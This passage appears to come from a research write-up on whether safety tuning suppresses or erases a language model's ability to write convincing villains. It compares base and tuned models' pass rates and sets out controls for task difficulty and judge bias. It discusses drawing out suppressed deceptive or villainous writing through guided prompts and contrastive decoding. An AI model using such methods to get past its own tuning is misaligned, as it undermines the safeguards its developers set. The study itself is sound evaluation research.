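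Maeve is the clearest case of suppression. With 10 samples, the base model has a 34% chance of producing at least one convincing Maeve, and the tuned model has a 13% chance. With 100 samples, the chances are 99% and 80%, so the tuned model is catching up. If the two models were equally good, a split of the 16 passes at least this favourable to the base model would occur about 4% of the time. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

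On the plain prompt, the tuned model wrote no convincing Rogers, but refusals left only 180 scenes to judge. The base model's pass rate is 3%. If the tuned model also passed 3% of the time when it agreed to write, the chance of seeing no passes in 180 scenes would be only 0.4%, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. With guided prompts, the tuned model wrote 21 convincing Rogers from its own plans. It can therefore invent a scheme for him and carry it out, but it seldom or never does so on the plain prompt. It is less clear whether tuning caused this gap, because the base model hasn't been given the same plans.

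The blackmailer is the best candidate for a lost ability. The base model wrote 10 convincing versions. The tuned model wrote none, with or without guidance, although it could write the hero in the same setting. Its true pass rate on the plain prompt could still be as high as 1%. The researcher could now try contrastive decoding, and if that produced convincing blackmailers, the ability would count as suppressed. If it didn't, the researcher could conclude that sampling, guidance and contrastive decoding had all failed to elicit the ability. This kind of test can't give stronger evidence that an ability is lost.

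The poisoner isn't useful for studying tuning, because the base model also failed and so did the tuned model's hero. This suggests that the scene is too hard or the pass mark too strict. Scoring a few banquet scenes by novelists would help show which.

### Rival explanations and their controls

A model may write weak villains because its training data contained few villains. The base model is a control for this because it learned from the same text. If it writes convincing Rogers, that text contained enough to learn from. Jun and colleagues' comparison of training stages includes this control, because all three versions of OLMo had the same pre-training. A scarcity of villains can't explain why fidelity fell between two of the versions, though it could explain part of the smaller gap before DPO.

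Jun and colleagues also found that invented characters scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher on CoSER than famous ones. A model can apparently play a character well without having read about that character, though it may still need to have read about others of the same kind.

Villains may also be harder to write than heroes, however the model was trained. Jun and colleagues concede that immoral profiles tend to contain more conflict and manipulation, which could make them harder to play. A test can control for this by comparing the villain with a hero who needs the same skills. Maeve's counterpart could be a resistance spy who has to charm her way past Erawan, with the same secret to keep and the same number of turns.

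The base and tuned models should each write both characters. Suppose the base model passes 4% of the time with each. If the tuned model passes 1% of the time with Maeve and 4% with the spy, tuning has made villainy rarer, and the difficulty of writing deceit doesn't explain the drop. If it passes 1% of the time with both, tuning has probably suppressed deceit in general, including deceit in a good cause. In the second case, a researcher who tested only the tuned model would see two equally low rates and might wrongly conclude that deceit is hard to write.

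Finally, the judge may be biased against villains. Testing it on villain and hero scenes by novelists before it scores any samples would control for this. A simple preference for kindness doesn't fit the results of the OLMo comparison well. If DPO made the villains gentler, a judge with that preference should have raised their fidelity scores, but those scores fell. Jun and colleagues make a similar argument about contrastive decoding, which strengthens the immoral parts of a character and still raised the judge's scores.

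Human raters also gave immoral characters lower marks under ordinary decoding, by 0.50 points with Qwen3-8B and 0.24 with Mistral-Small, although they were instructed not to reward or penalise a character's morals. Part of the gap between heroes and villains is therefore probably real. A judge could still deduct a little from every villain, which would inflate the gap. That bias would largely cancel out when comparing two versions of one model, unless the judge deducts more from the more menacing version.
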